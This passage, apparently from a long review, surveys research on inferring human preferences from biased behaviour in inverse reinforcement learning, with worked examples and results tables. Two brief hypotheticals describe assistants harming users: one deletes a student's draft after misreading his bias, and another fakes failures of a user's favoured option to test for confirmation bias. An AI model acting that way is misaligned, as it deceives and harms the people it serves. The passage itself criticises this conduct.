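This claim is a conjecture, because anyone who could define a reasonable pair formally would probably have solved the problem already. Part of the case for it is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A complete model of behaviour has to include the size of every such effect.

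Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary. People disagree about which answers to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The intended pair therefore contains information about both the person judging and the person whose behaviour it explains. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour.

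*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* gives a later example, an auction of milk and dark chocolate. Just before the bidding, the announcer mentions either 60 or 0, and the bidder's offer moves €10 towards that number. The number may have biased her, or she may enjoy naming prices close to one she has just heard. She also bids more for the milk chocolate, which the announcer calls "sweet", than for the dark, which he calls "sour". She may prefer milk chocolate, or she may prefer dark and be reacting to the words. Combining explanations like these gives six pairs that produce identical bids, so identifying the right one takes about 2.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 6) that the bids don't contain.

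None of this quite establishes the conjecture, because the shortest description of a set of facts can contain more information than the facts themselves. Newton's laws and the planets' starting positions imply what would have happened if Mars had been heavier, which no record of the planets' actual movements can show. Yet they may well be the shortest description of that record. Similarly, if the smoker's brain holds something like a reward function and plans with it, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain both the reward function and the planning method. The indifferent model would then contain them too, in its instructions for reproducing what she does, and would be slightly longer than the intended pair.

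A brain seems unlikely to divide so neatly into goals and planning, so the conjecture is probably true of real people. But it is much less certain than the theorems. The proofs show that simplicity can't favour the intended pair by more than a few bits, but not that it favours the wrong ones.

### Stricter standards for an explanation

One could also count a program's running time. The greedy pair looks slow, because its model has to work out what she would do separately for each action it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a model that can read the reward function's source code could detect the trick and run the policy only once. The indifferent pair is about as fast as the policy anyway.

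Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't help, since a reward of zero is as simple as possible. Limiting the complexity of the model alone doesn't help either, since the greedy model is extremely simple. Requiring the two to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them, such as a model that is indifferent when the smoker is dependent and greedy when she is free.

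A real theory of planning ought to apply to more than one person. If a single model has to explain people who behave differently, the indifferent model fails, because it gives all of them the same policy. The greedy model passes, because the observer can give each person a reward for whatever that person does. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, accordingly maintains that the result still holds when the observer pools the policies of everyone in the world. (Even the indifferent model returns if the observer treats all these policies as one and includes the person's identity in the state.)

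A commenter on an earlier post by Armstrong, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, proposes a more promising combination: the reward function should be simple, and the person should be much better than chance at maximising it. Requiring simplicity excludes the greedy pair for anyone whose behaviour is complicated, because that pair's reward function contains her whole policy. Requiring better-than-chance performance excludes the reversed pairs and the reward of zero. But the commenter concedes that this combination would tend to pick out simple intermediate aims, so an observer might conclude that someone who earns money for many different purposes just wants money.

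In his introduction to a repost of the same piece, Rohin Shah notes that its proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He finds the proof suggestive, but it doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, the ways machine-learning methods penalise complicated solutions. Armstrong and Mindermann ran no experiments, and one NeurIPS reviewer objected that methods with regularisation still perform well enough in practice. That is a reasonable defence of those methods if the aim is to imitate a competent demonstrator, but an assistant that is supposed to avoid repeating her mistakes must do more than imitate her.

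### What she says, and what her brain does

If the smoker tells the observer that she wants to quit, her statement is part of her policy, so any pair of planner and reward that explains everything she does also explains the statement. Armstrong compares this to listening to a dishonest politician, whose speech is evidence of something, but not necessarily of what the politician claims. The same applies to everything people have written about their own motives. An observer can't use any of it without some idea of when people are sincere, joking or deceiving themselves.

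Brain data would show how the behaviour comes about. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which very few hands could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These two goals have opposite rewards, and the call fits both. Brain data could reveal which goal she has by showing whether she calculated the odds from the cards or studied Bob.

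This works only if the observer knows which parts of her brain represent cards, Bob and winning. *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access* describes a hypothetical diagram of an agent, complete except for its labels. If beliefs and preferences both receive observations and both feed into a module that selects actions, the diagram would look the same with their labels swapped. One could also label nearly the whole agent the "action selector", which recreates the indifferent model.

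Sometimes even fully understanding a machine's program isn't enough to determine what the machine wants. Armstrong's earlier post describes a machine that starts by pressing button A and switches between A and button B each time an outsider presses X. Pressing X might override the machine's wish to press A, free it from an obligation that had kept it from pressing B, or change which button it enjoys. Another commenter replies that the answer depends on the machine's evolutionary fitness, and that X has damaged the machine if it is less fit afterwards.

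Armstrong and Mindermann consider a related idea, that many biases were efficient uses of limited brainpower in the environments where people evolved. This might narrow down the possible behavioural models. They expect this approach to be extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A couple who use contraception, for example, are presumably not making a mistake. Evolutionary history could still provide evidence about how people plan without determining what they want, but someone would have to decide how to separate the two.

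### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They compare this to David Hume's argument that claims about what ought to be don't follow from claims about what is, treating behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

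The comparison fits some cases better than others. Whether the gym member ought to exercise when her preferences conflict could well be the kind of question Hume had in mind. But whether the smoker believes that abstaining would never free her looks like an ordinary fact about her. An observer who can't establish it from her actions has the same difficulty as anyone inferring a hidden cause. A list of known biases won't always help either, because defining biases as departures from a person's preferences would be circular, as *What are biases, anyway* points out.

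People infer each other's wishes all the time, and those they observe often agree with the guess. *Is my result wrong* attributes this agreement to a capacity for empathy that evolution has made much the same in everyone, so two onlookers usually reach the same conclusion about a third person, and she reaches it about herself. This shared capacity supplies the normative assumptions, so the agreement does not refute the argument that such assumptions are needed. The capacity is not identical across cultures, though, and it may become unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

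A programmer's own judgement can enter a system in this way without anyone noticing. A programmer who trains a clickbait filter has to collect examples of articles that people click on but don't really want to read. When the filter removes a good article, the programmer treats the removal as a bug and corrects it. Each correction feels technical, but it also adds the programmer's judgement about what readers want.

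A commenter on the same post replies that a similar proof would show that computers have no files, since a physicist could predict everything a computer does without mentioning them. Yet we have a workable definition of a file, which is roughly what appears when someone opens the file viewer. The commenter suggests defining values in a similar way, so that a person's actions serve her values better than most alternative actions would. This is a fair reason not to conclude that people have no values. But the definition is also a normative assumption, and a designer would have to build it in whether she regarded it as a discovery or a choice.

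### How much someone has to assume

The most absurd pairs are easy to reject. Another commenter on Armstrong's earlier post says he picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems enough to rule out the idea that people pursue the opposite of what they want. Armstrong agrees that a single judgement can eliminate any particular pair. But he argues that a great many would remain, including many simpler than the intended one, and that anyone who added enough examples to exclude them all would in effect have written the reward function by hand.

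His opponent replies, and it seems right, that each example excludes a whole class of bad explanations. A yes-or-no judgement can eliminate half of the remaining possibilities, so 100 well-chosen ones could in principle single out one pair from about 10^30. Whether a modest set of assumptions is enough depends on how many bits the intended pair contains beyond the policy, which nobody has measured, and on how well a system generalises from the judgements it receives, which has to be tested by experiment.

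Armstrong hopes it will be enough for people to label some clear cases, such as a particular instance of anchoring as a bias, and add general premises, such as that people are at least weakly rational. A system that learned from these roughly what a preference is could then treat psychology papers and novels as information, not just as things people wrote. In a July 2020 talk, he guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest and the remaining 98% easy. His research agenda similarly has people supply the assumptions and leaves most of the inference to the AI (discussed in the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*).

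Structural assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, could also help. In the discussion after the talk, Daniel Filan suggested defining preference more richly than as anything in a person's head that affects her decisions. Armstrong agreed, but said the structural assumptions he had tried fell well short of what was needed.

Armstrong also describes a pessimistic scenario, in which preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate. The system's categories would then fit those examples but fail on other cases, and greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories would be poorly defined. Anchoring is a worrying case, since Armstrong considers it formally very close to a taste. A system that had learned to discount the influence of a number mentioned by an auctioneer might also discount the bidder's liking for milk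 chocolate.

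## Data that can separate bias from preference

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how the person plans. For time-inconsistent people, an observer may get around it by using data from varied delays and commitment contracts, because biased and unbiased people respond to them differently. Other researchers have looked for data that would help when the observer doesn't know the form or size of the bias. Each method replaces the assumption that the person is rational with another assumption, so its value depends on whether the new assumption is more plausible.

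### Practice tasks with known rewards

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) ask whether a system can learn a person's biases from data. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A Boltzmann model can't determine whether he underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A system that assumes the wrong bias might do worse. If it attributed his behaviour to hyperbolic discounting, it might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that he could write it again.

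Their behavioural model is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. If the rewards are known, they can train the network to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. Once the network is trained, they can hold it fixed and adjust the rewards to match the behaviour instead.

One of their methods first trains the network on tasks where the observer knows the rewards, then uses it to infer rewards in new tasks. Reddy and colleagues used the same two steps to learn a demonstrator's false beliefs, but this network can in principle learn any kind of planning error. The other method needs no known rewards. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour. Starting from an optimal planner favours explanations in which she is nearly rational.

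Both methods assume that she plans the same way in similar tasks. That assumption alone doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, in which she minimises −R. Known rewards rule it out. A near-rational start doesn't strictly rule it out, but makes the method unlikely to arrive at that explanation.

Shah and colleagues tested the methods on 12 simulated demonstrators in random 14 × 14 grids, each containing seven squares with a positive or negative reward. Six made no random errors: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much reward an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible, averaged over each group.

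| Demonstrators | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from known rewards | Learn from near-rational start | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six without noise | 87% | 75% | 87% | 84–87% | 96% |
| Six with noise | 47% | 85% | 92% | 86% | 48% |
| All 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 85–86% | 72% |

The ranges cover two ways of fitting the network and the rewards. Learning from known rewards did best overall, but only because it did better with the noisy demonstrators. With the others, it did no better than assuming the demonstrator was optimal. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because even a biased demonstrator usually ends up at the best square. An observer who assumes she is optimal can then identify that square, and a planner can do nearly as well as possible by going there and staying. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the inferred rewards of the other squares are right.

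Learning from known rewards also did not help in every case. For the noisy naive discounter, it scored 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for assuming Boltzmann rationality. For the noisy overconfident planner, it scored 79.2%, compared with 84.1%.

Part of the difficulty is that a neural network plans less accurately than the exact equations. When the demonstrator was optimal, inference scored 98% with an exact planner and about 87% with the learned networks. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases, which seems too strong because an optimal demonstrator is the most favourable case for the exact planner. The exact planner scored only 9% for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, and its average over all 12 demonstrators was well below that of either learning method.

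Without the near-rational start, the method that had no known rewards scored between −4% and 3%, roughly what one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

Starting with a near-rational planner can also lead to the wrong answer. If a smoker wants to quit but looks only one day ahead, a far-sighted Boltzmann planner with R-smoke reproduces her behaviour perfectly, so a method that started with that planner would find no evidence for changing it. Known rewards could correct this, but only if the observer can find tasks where her goal is clear and she plans the way she does about cigarettes. Chess may not be such a task, since she may think ten moves ahead when she plays. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, but their experiments don't test that case, because each simulated demonstrator had the same bias throughout.

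### A bias that choices cannot reveal

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a bias in how someone perceives the results of her choices. A user repeatedly chooses among options, each with a fixed probability of success that she doesn't know. She wants successes and learns from experience. An assistant sees her choices but not their results.

Suppose she perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. These probabilities never change, so this is a static bias. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, she perceives a success with probability

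ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, she perceives a 60% chance of success as 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 51%. She perceives chances of 20%, 35% and 50% as 27%, 36% and 45%.

An unbiased user could have four options that really do succeed 27%, 36%, 45% and 51% of the time. If this user and the biased one start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, their choices are statistically identical. After the same perceived results, they hold the same beliefs, so one is as likely as the other to choose any given option next. They are also equally likely to perceive a success from that option. This holds at every step, so even an endless record of choices would not change the assistant's estimate of whether the user is biased. In simulations with up to 800 choices, classifiers were right half the time.

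This bias doesn't change which option is best, so an assistant that doesn't detect it could still recommend the right one. If u is lower than v, the order reverses. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, an option that succeeds 60% of the time seems to succeed 50%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time seems to succeed 70%. The user will come to prefer the worse option, and an assistant that relies on her choices will recommend it.

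The result depends on the assistant not seeing the outcomes. When Biechy and colleagues let a simulated observer see them, it could learn whether the user was biased. In practice, an assistant can often see part of an outcome, such as how late a train was, but not how much the passenger minded.

### Making an option fail on purpose

The more confident a user with confirmation bias is in an option, the more likely she is to perceive its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can get stuck with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, the best option succeeded 80% of the time, but 46% of users became locked into an option they had initially favoured, which succeeded only 50% of the time. The researchers have not settled whether choices alone could reveal this bias.

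An assistant that controls the outcomes can reveal the bias by making the favoured option fail. Suppose the user's initial belief is equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so she expects the option to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user has the equivalent of five successes in 22 attempts, so she expects success 23% of the time and will probably choose another option. A user who perceived all the failures as successes expects success 95% of the time and will probably choose the same option again. In simulations, the next choice after about 16 forced failures identified the biased users with 95% accuracy.

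In that version, the assistant also makes the user keep choosing the failing option. Biechy and colleagues tested a gentler version that spoils the option only when she picks it herself. It needed 27 rounds instead of 16 to reach the same accuracy, but an unbiased user suffered an average of 9.6 failures instead of 16.1 because she soon moved on to something else.

The test works best on people with an extreme bias. In the main simulations, biased users initially misperceived more than 99.9% of failures. When that share started at about 89% instead, the gentle version did not reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds.

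Forced failures can't reveal a static bias if v = 0, because the user never mistakes a failure for a success and so sees a forced failure just as an unbiased user would. If v is above zero, forced failures affect the two users differently, but Biechy and colleagues don't work out how many an assistant would need to tell them apart. They consider only forced failures, but forced successes should expose a user with u = 0.75 and v = 0, because she would miss a quarter of them. She would presumably also mind them less than forced failures.

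Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen failures in a row would exasperate most people, and argue that real systems should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, with evidence those people can check. Deception also makes the results harder to interpret. For example, a diner who keeps going to a café that her app says is closed may have walked past and seen that it was open. An unbiased user might also give up something good for her because the assistant sabotaged it.

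Researchers can sometimes intervene honestly, for example by giving correct information to the smoker who believes that abstaining will never free her from her addiction. If she keeps smoking, though, the result is hard to interpret, because she may be content to smoke, short-sighted or unconvinced by the information.

### Demonstrators whose mistakes have a known limit

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that several people imperfectly pursue the same reward function. They don't model the bias, but assume the observer has an upper bound on how much reward each person loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The observer keeps only the reward functions under which each person's loss is within that person's bound, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

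Suppose ten drivers choose between two routes, the better one worth 1 and the other 0. One driver takes the better route 99% of the time and loses 0.01 on average. The other nine always take the worse route and lose 1. An observer who knows these average losses can rule out any reward function that values the worse route more than about 0.01 above the better one, because the first driver would then lose more than 0.01 on average.

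A maximum-entropy model fitted to all ten drivers would tend to favour the route that nine of them take. Giving the nine a lower β than the careful driver reduces their influence, but the model will still favour their route if there are enough bad drivers. Kim and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that the maximum-entropy method can be badly wrong when their own method is almost exactly right.

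They also prove that accurate inference is possible without a near-optimal demonstrator, if the demonstrators between them cover enough different behaviour. For every seriously wrong reward function, there must be a demonstrator who meets two conditions. She must be within δ of her bound under some reward function that makes the truly best behaviour optimal, and she must fall further behind that behaviour under the wrong function. She then exceeds her bound under the wrong function, so the observer can reject it. The truly best behaviour loses at most δ under any reward function that survives.

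This condition is demanding. Suppose there are three routes, and A is worth 1 while B and C are worth 0. One driver splits her trips evenly between A and B, and another splits hers evenly between A and C, so each loses 0.5 on average. The first driver's trips alone don't rule out a reward function that is 1 for B and 0 for the others, since she would still lose only 0.5. The second driver's trips do rule it out, because she never takes B and would lose 1. But both drivers' trips are compatible with B being worth 2/3, C 1/3 and A 0, since neither driver would lose more than 0.5. Although the two drivers together cover every route, adding the second driver reduces the largest possible loss from always taking A only from 1 to 2/3.

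Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how much the truly best behaviour would lose under the inferred reward function. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this loss fell from 0.39 to 0.04 with the method they tested, but only from 0.56 to 0.55 with the maximum-entropy method.

A second experiment used a language model and arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool, such as addition, and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers checked whether the trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

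The comparison with the maximum-entropy method isn't entirely fair, though, because only the new method had examples of the demonstrators' mistake. When many reward functions are feasible, the new method picks the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline of clearly worse behaviour. In the arithmetic experiment, the baseline answers had "unknown" in place of every tool, which is the same mistake the demonstrators made. Some of the new method's advantage may come from those examples rather than from the bounds.

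All of the guarantees require the declared bounds to be true. If someone wrongly declares that the nine bad drivers also lose at most 0.01, the observer will conclude that the two routes are almost equally good. No one can detect the error from the data, because a reward function that assigns everything the same value satisfies any set of bounds.

It is also unclear where true bounds would come from. To say how far a smoker falls short of her own best behaviour, an observer would already have to know a good deal about what she wants. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown bounds, and in both experiments they set every bound to 0.1, even when the demonstrators differed in skill. But tuning needs a trusted measure of success. An observer who checks results against more of the same biased behaviour may choose the bounds that best reproduce the bias.

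The method seems better suited to skills than to tastes. People who label arithmetic answers mostly want the same thing, and researchers can test their accuracy. Smokers may want different things, so they could behave differently because their values differ. Even for skills, the method has trouble with mistakes that everyone makes. If every driver wrongly believes that a bridge is closed, data from more drivers will not show how good the route across it is.

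### People who are still finding out what they like

Some mistakes disappear with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. An observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it. Ordinary IRL would treat her early experiments as evidence of her tastes.

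They study two assumptions about how she learns. The weaker one is that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well by always assuming that her latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and she loses at most 100 in total over 10,000 choices, the observer's recommendations lose at most 101. In a task with several states, the observer can do the same separately in each state, with an extra loss of at most 1 per state.

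But a no-regret learner need not reveal how much she values anything. If the viewer watches only thrillers from the start, she may love thrillers and get nothing from other films, or she may like all genres equally. She has no regret in either case, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee its error in the rewards will shrink over time. The observer could recommend another thriller but would not know what to suggest if none were left.

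The stronger assumption is that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that converge to the true ones. The observer can then learn from her mistakes, as with the Boltzmann-rational smoker. Taking the logarithm of each option's share of her choices and dividing by β gives the rewards up to an additive constant.

Suppose β = 1 and, once she knows her tastes, she chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. Thrillers are then worth ln 2 (about 0.69) more to her than comedies, and comedies ln 3 (about 1.10) more than documentaries. If she divided her first 100 choices evenly among the genres, the observer would typically estimate these gaps as 0.64 and 0.90 after 1,000 choices, and as 0.69 and 1.08 after 10,000. The early choices distort the estimate for documentaries most, because a few extra viewings change a small share a lot. The error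 bound that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove also gets worse as the rarest option gets rarer.

If the person's total estimation error after T choices grows in proportion to √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error per choice goes to zero. But the observer still has to know β, and in tasks with several states, potential shaping leaves the reward function ambiguous.

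Both versions assume that experience corrects the person's mistakes. A user with confirmation bias may settle permanently on a bad option, and an observer who assumed that she was learning would conclude that she prefers it. The smoker who never tries to quit because she believes it would be useless has also stopped learning, but to an observer she looks like someone who knows she wants to smoke.

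### Close calls

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that a person's uncertainty about the facts can make her preferences easier to infer. They study single yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. The only preference that affects the decision is how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other, so they assign a loss of c to treating a healthy patient and 1 − c to missing a heart attack. They assume that either mistake is worse than the corresponding right decision, so c lies between 0 and 1.

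If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating the patient has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. The doctor should therefore treat when q is at least c. If she treats patients with a 10% risk but not those with an 8% risk, c is between 0.08 and 0.10. This means she considers missing a heart attack between 9 and 11.5 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

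An observer learns nothing about c from patients whose condition is obvious, because any doctor would treat the ones with a heart attack and send the others home. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is like this, the observer cannot identify c from any number of decisions. Uncertain cases work like the gambles that Amin and Singh's experimenter offers, except that they arise in the doctor's normal work.

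Precision depends on how many cases fall near her threshold. Estimating c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ takes at most ln(2/δ)/(pε) observed decisions, where p is the density of cases around the threshold. If the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and about 370 decisions are enough to get within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, about 3,700 are enough. No method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

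The approach also works for a doctor who ignores some of the data, if the observer knows which data she uses. Suppose a patient's risk is 5% based on his blood pressure and heart rate alone, but 60% when his electrocardiogram is included, and the doctor sends him home. An observer who assumes she read the electrocardiogram will infer that c is above 0.6, meaning that she considers unnecessary treatment worse than a missed heart attack. But if she looked only at his blood pressure and heart rate, her decision implies only that c is above 0.05.

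If the observer doesn't know which data she ignores, recovery may still be possible but takes many more decisions. Making the estimate ten times as precise then takes up to about a hundred times as many decisions, rather than ten times as many. Recovery also requires a smoothness condition. Roughly, if a doctor who used different data could act almost exactly as she does at her actual threshold, the same must be true at nearby thresholds. Laidlaw and Russell give a case in which this condition fails and even an unlimited number of observed decisions does not reveal c.

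A bound on the doctor's mistakes, like those that Kim and colleagues use, would not be enough to identify her preferences, and would be less useful than knowing how she goes wrong. Suppose the risks are spread evenly, she treats anyone with a risk of at least 20%, and the observer knows only that her average loss is within 0.005 of the minimum. Using a threshold of t when the right one is c adds (t − c)²/2 to the average loss, so c could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. A missed heart attack could therefore be nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment or little more than twice as bad. Laidlaw and Russell make the general point that a small bound on the loss doesn't identify c, however many decisions the observer sees.

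Their method requires the doctor to judge probabilities correctly from the data she uses. Suppose c is 0.2, so she regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as unnecessary treatment, but she overestimates small risks by a factor of two. She will treat anyone whose real risk is at least 10%, exactly like an accurate doctor who regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad. Observing more close calls won't distinguish the two doctors. Laidlaw and Russell leave such distortions to future work, although psychologists have found that people often misjudge or misuse probabilities. The observer also needs to know the true risks, and the results cover only single decisions between two options.

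### What takes the place of rationality

| Added data or assumption | What the observer assumes instead of rationality | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with known rewards (Shah and colleagues) | She plans the same way in the new tasks | Her biases differ between tasks |
| Near-rational start (Shah and colleagues) | The right explanation is close to a rational one | A rational planner with the wrong rewards already fits |
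| Forced failures (Biechy and colleagues) | Her bias grows with her confidence | The bias is mild, or static with v = 0 |
| Several demonstrators (Kim and colleagues) | They share a reward function and the bounds are true | The bounds are false or too loose |
| Choices made while learning (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Experience corrects her mistakes | She settles on a bad option |
| Uncertain decisions (Laidlaw and Russell) | She judges risks correctly from the data she uses | She distorts the probabilities |

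An observer can test some of these assumptions more easily than others. To check whether a person plans the same way across tasks, the observer can hold back a few tasks with known rewards and see whether the learned planner predicts her behaviour in them. The observer can also check whether a person uses all the available data. For example, a doctor who treats a patient with a 10% risk and sends home one with a 20% risk is evidently not doing so. But the observer cannot detect false bounds from the data, and someone who has learned what she likes can behave just like someone who stopped searching too soon.

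Combining the methods could fill some of their gaps. For example, the observer could ask the doctor to estimate the risks of past patients whose diagnoses are now certain, and pay her for accuracy. Because the reward for this task is known, her estimates would show whether she doubles small risks. The observer could then correct for this before inferring c from her decisions, if she judges risks the same way on a busy ward as in a quiz.

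## When the assumed model of the person is slightly wrong

Any correction for a person's biases will be slightly wrong. For example, an observer might model a doctor as treating small risks as twice their actual size, when she only roughly doubles them, most of the time. This would hardly matter if small errors in the behavioural model caused only small errors in the inferred rewards, and better psychology would then steadily improve the inferences. Two groups of researchers have studied whether the errors stay small, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

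### What it means to tolerate a mistake

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumed behavioural model f and the true one g. If R is the true reward function, an observer with unlimited data infers some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The assumed model is robust to misspecification with g if, for every R, all such R′ are equivalent to R.

"Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines when an assumed model of a person's behaviour, f, is robust to the person actually behaving according to a different model, g. The reward function inferred using f, R′, must be equivalent to the person's true reward function, R. The paper uses two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R′ and R to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that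 f and g differ, that using f would yield an equivalent reward function if f were correct, and that g never produces behaviour that f cannot explain.

| Assumed model | Departures that leave the optimal policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
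| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

An observer who assumes optimal behaviour treats everything the person does as a best action, so any lapse changes the answer. Lapses affect a Boltzmann observer's inferences much less. Suppose the two-state smoker who wants to quit smokes out of habit on a random fifth of her dependent days, so that she abstains on 58% of those days instead of 73%. A Boltzmann observer infers that a free day is worth about 3.4 to her, rather than its true value of 5, but still concludes that she should abstain. If habit took over much more often, the observer would conclude that she should smoke.

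An observer can identify the best action correctly and still rank the others in the wrong order. Suppose thrillers are worth 2 to a viewer, comedies 1 and documentaries 0, but the menu lists documentaries before comedies, so she watches thrillers on 67% of evenings, documentaries on 24% and comedies on 9%. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 correctly infers that she likes thrillers best, but gives documentaries a value of 1 and comedies 0. If the thrillers run out, it will recommend a documentary when she would prefer a comedy.

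The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are not interchangeable either, because a maximum-entropy demonstrator values having many acceptable options. Suppose one café serves a single dish worth 1 and another serves ten dishes worth 0.5 each. Without discounting, and with a weight of 1 on randomness, the maximum-entropy demonstrator goes to the second café 86% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model would wrongly infer that the second café has the better food.

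A wrong β is harmless by both standards, because it only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same rescaling for maximum-entropy experts. The rescaling argument applies to a person who is more erratic than the observer thinks, but not to one who is careful at work and careless at home. Her β varies between states, so the observer can still identify her best actions but may get the rest of the ranking wrong.

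### A wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove that no such tolerance exists for a wrong discount factor. Their theorem covers every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all three standard ones, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

Suppose a woman can go to a dental check-up or skip it, and skipping has a reward of 0. The visit has a reward of −8, and the healthy teeth afterwards have a reward of 10. Her γ is 0.9, so going is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, and with β = 1 she goes 73% of the time. An observer who believes that her γ is 0.8 looks for a visit reward e and a later reward y that satisfy e + 0.8y = 1.

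| Reward function | Visit | Afterwards | Value of going at γ = 0.8 | Value of going at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −8 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate A | −8 | 11.25 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Candidate B | 9 | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate C | 17 | −20 | 1 | −1 |

All three candidates fit her behaviour perfectly under the observer's model. They differ by potential shaping at the wrong γ, as R-fitness and R-ache did in the gym example. The shaping can be of any size, and its effects cancel at γ = 0.8 but not at 0.9. Candidate C adds 25 to candidate A's reward for the visit and subtracts 31.25 from the later reward, which is enough to make going to the dentist a mistake at 0.9.

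An assistant that plans with the same wrong γ it used for the inference would still give good advice here, since going is worth 1 under every candidate at 0.8. In the same environment, the two errors cancel. The trouble starts if someone corrects γ only at the planning stage, or if the environment changes. Suppose the benefits arrive one step later. Going is then worth −8 + 0.81 × 10 = 0.1 to her, so she should still go, but an assistant with candidate A and a γ of 0.8 values it at −0.8 and advises against it. (She would lose only 0.1 by following that advice.)

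The result for a wrong transition function is similar, but uses S′-redistribution instead of potential shaping. Consider a walker on ice who tries to step right and is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour which reward function she has. An observer who wrongly believes that she always goes straight would take the first function to reward stepping right and the second to penalise it.

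Some restrictions on the rewards remove the problem. For example, if only one transition in the environment has a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

### How large the error can be

The 2023 definition treats a near miss and a disaster alike, and Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct γ would give nearly correct results. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how far apart two reward functions are. They use a distance called STARC, which takes three steps:

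1. Among all the versions of a reward function that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, take the one with the smallest numbers (the smallest sum of squares).
2. Divide it by its length, so that the units don't matter.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the straight-line distance between the results.

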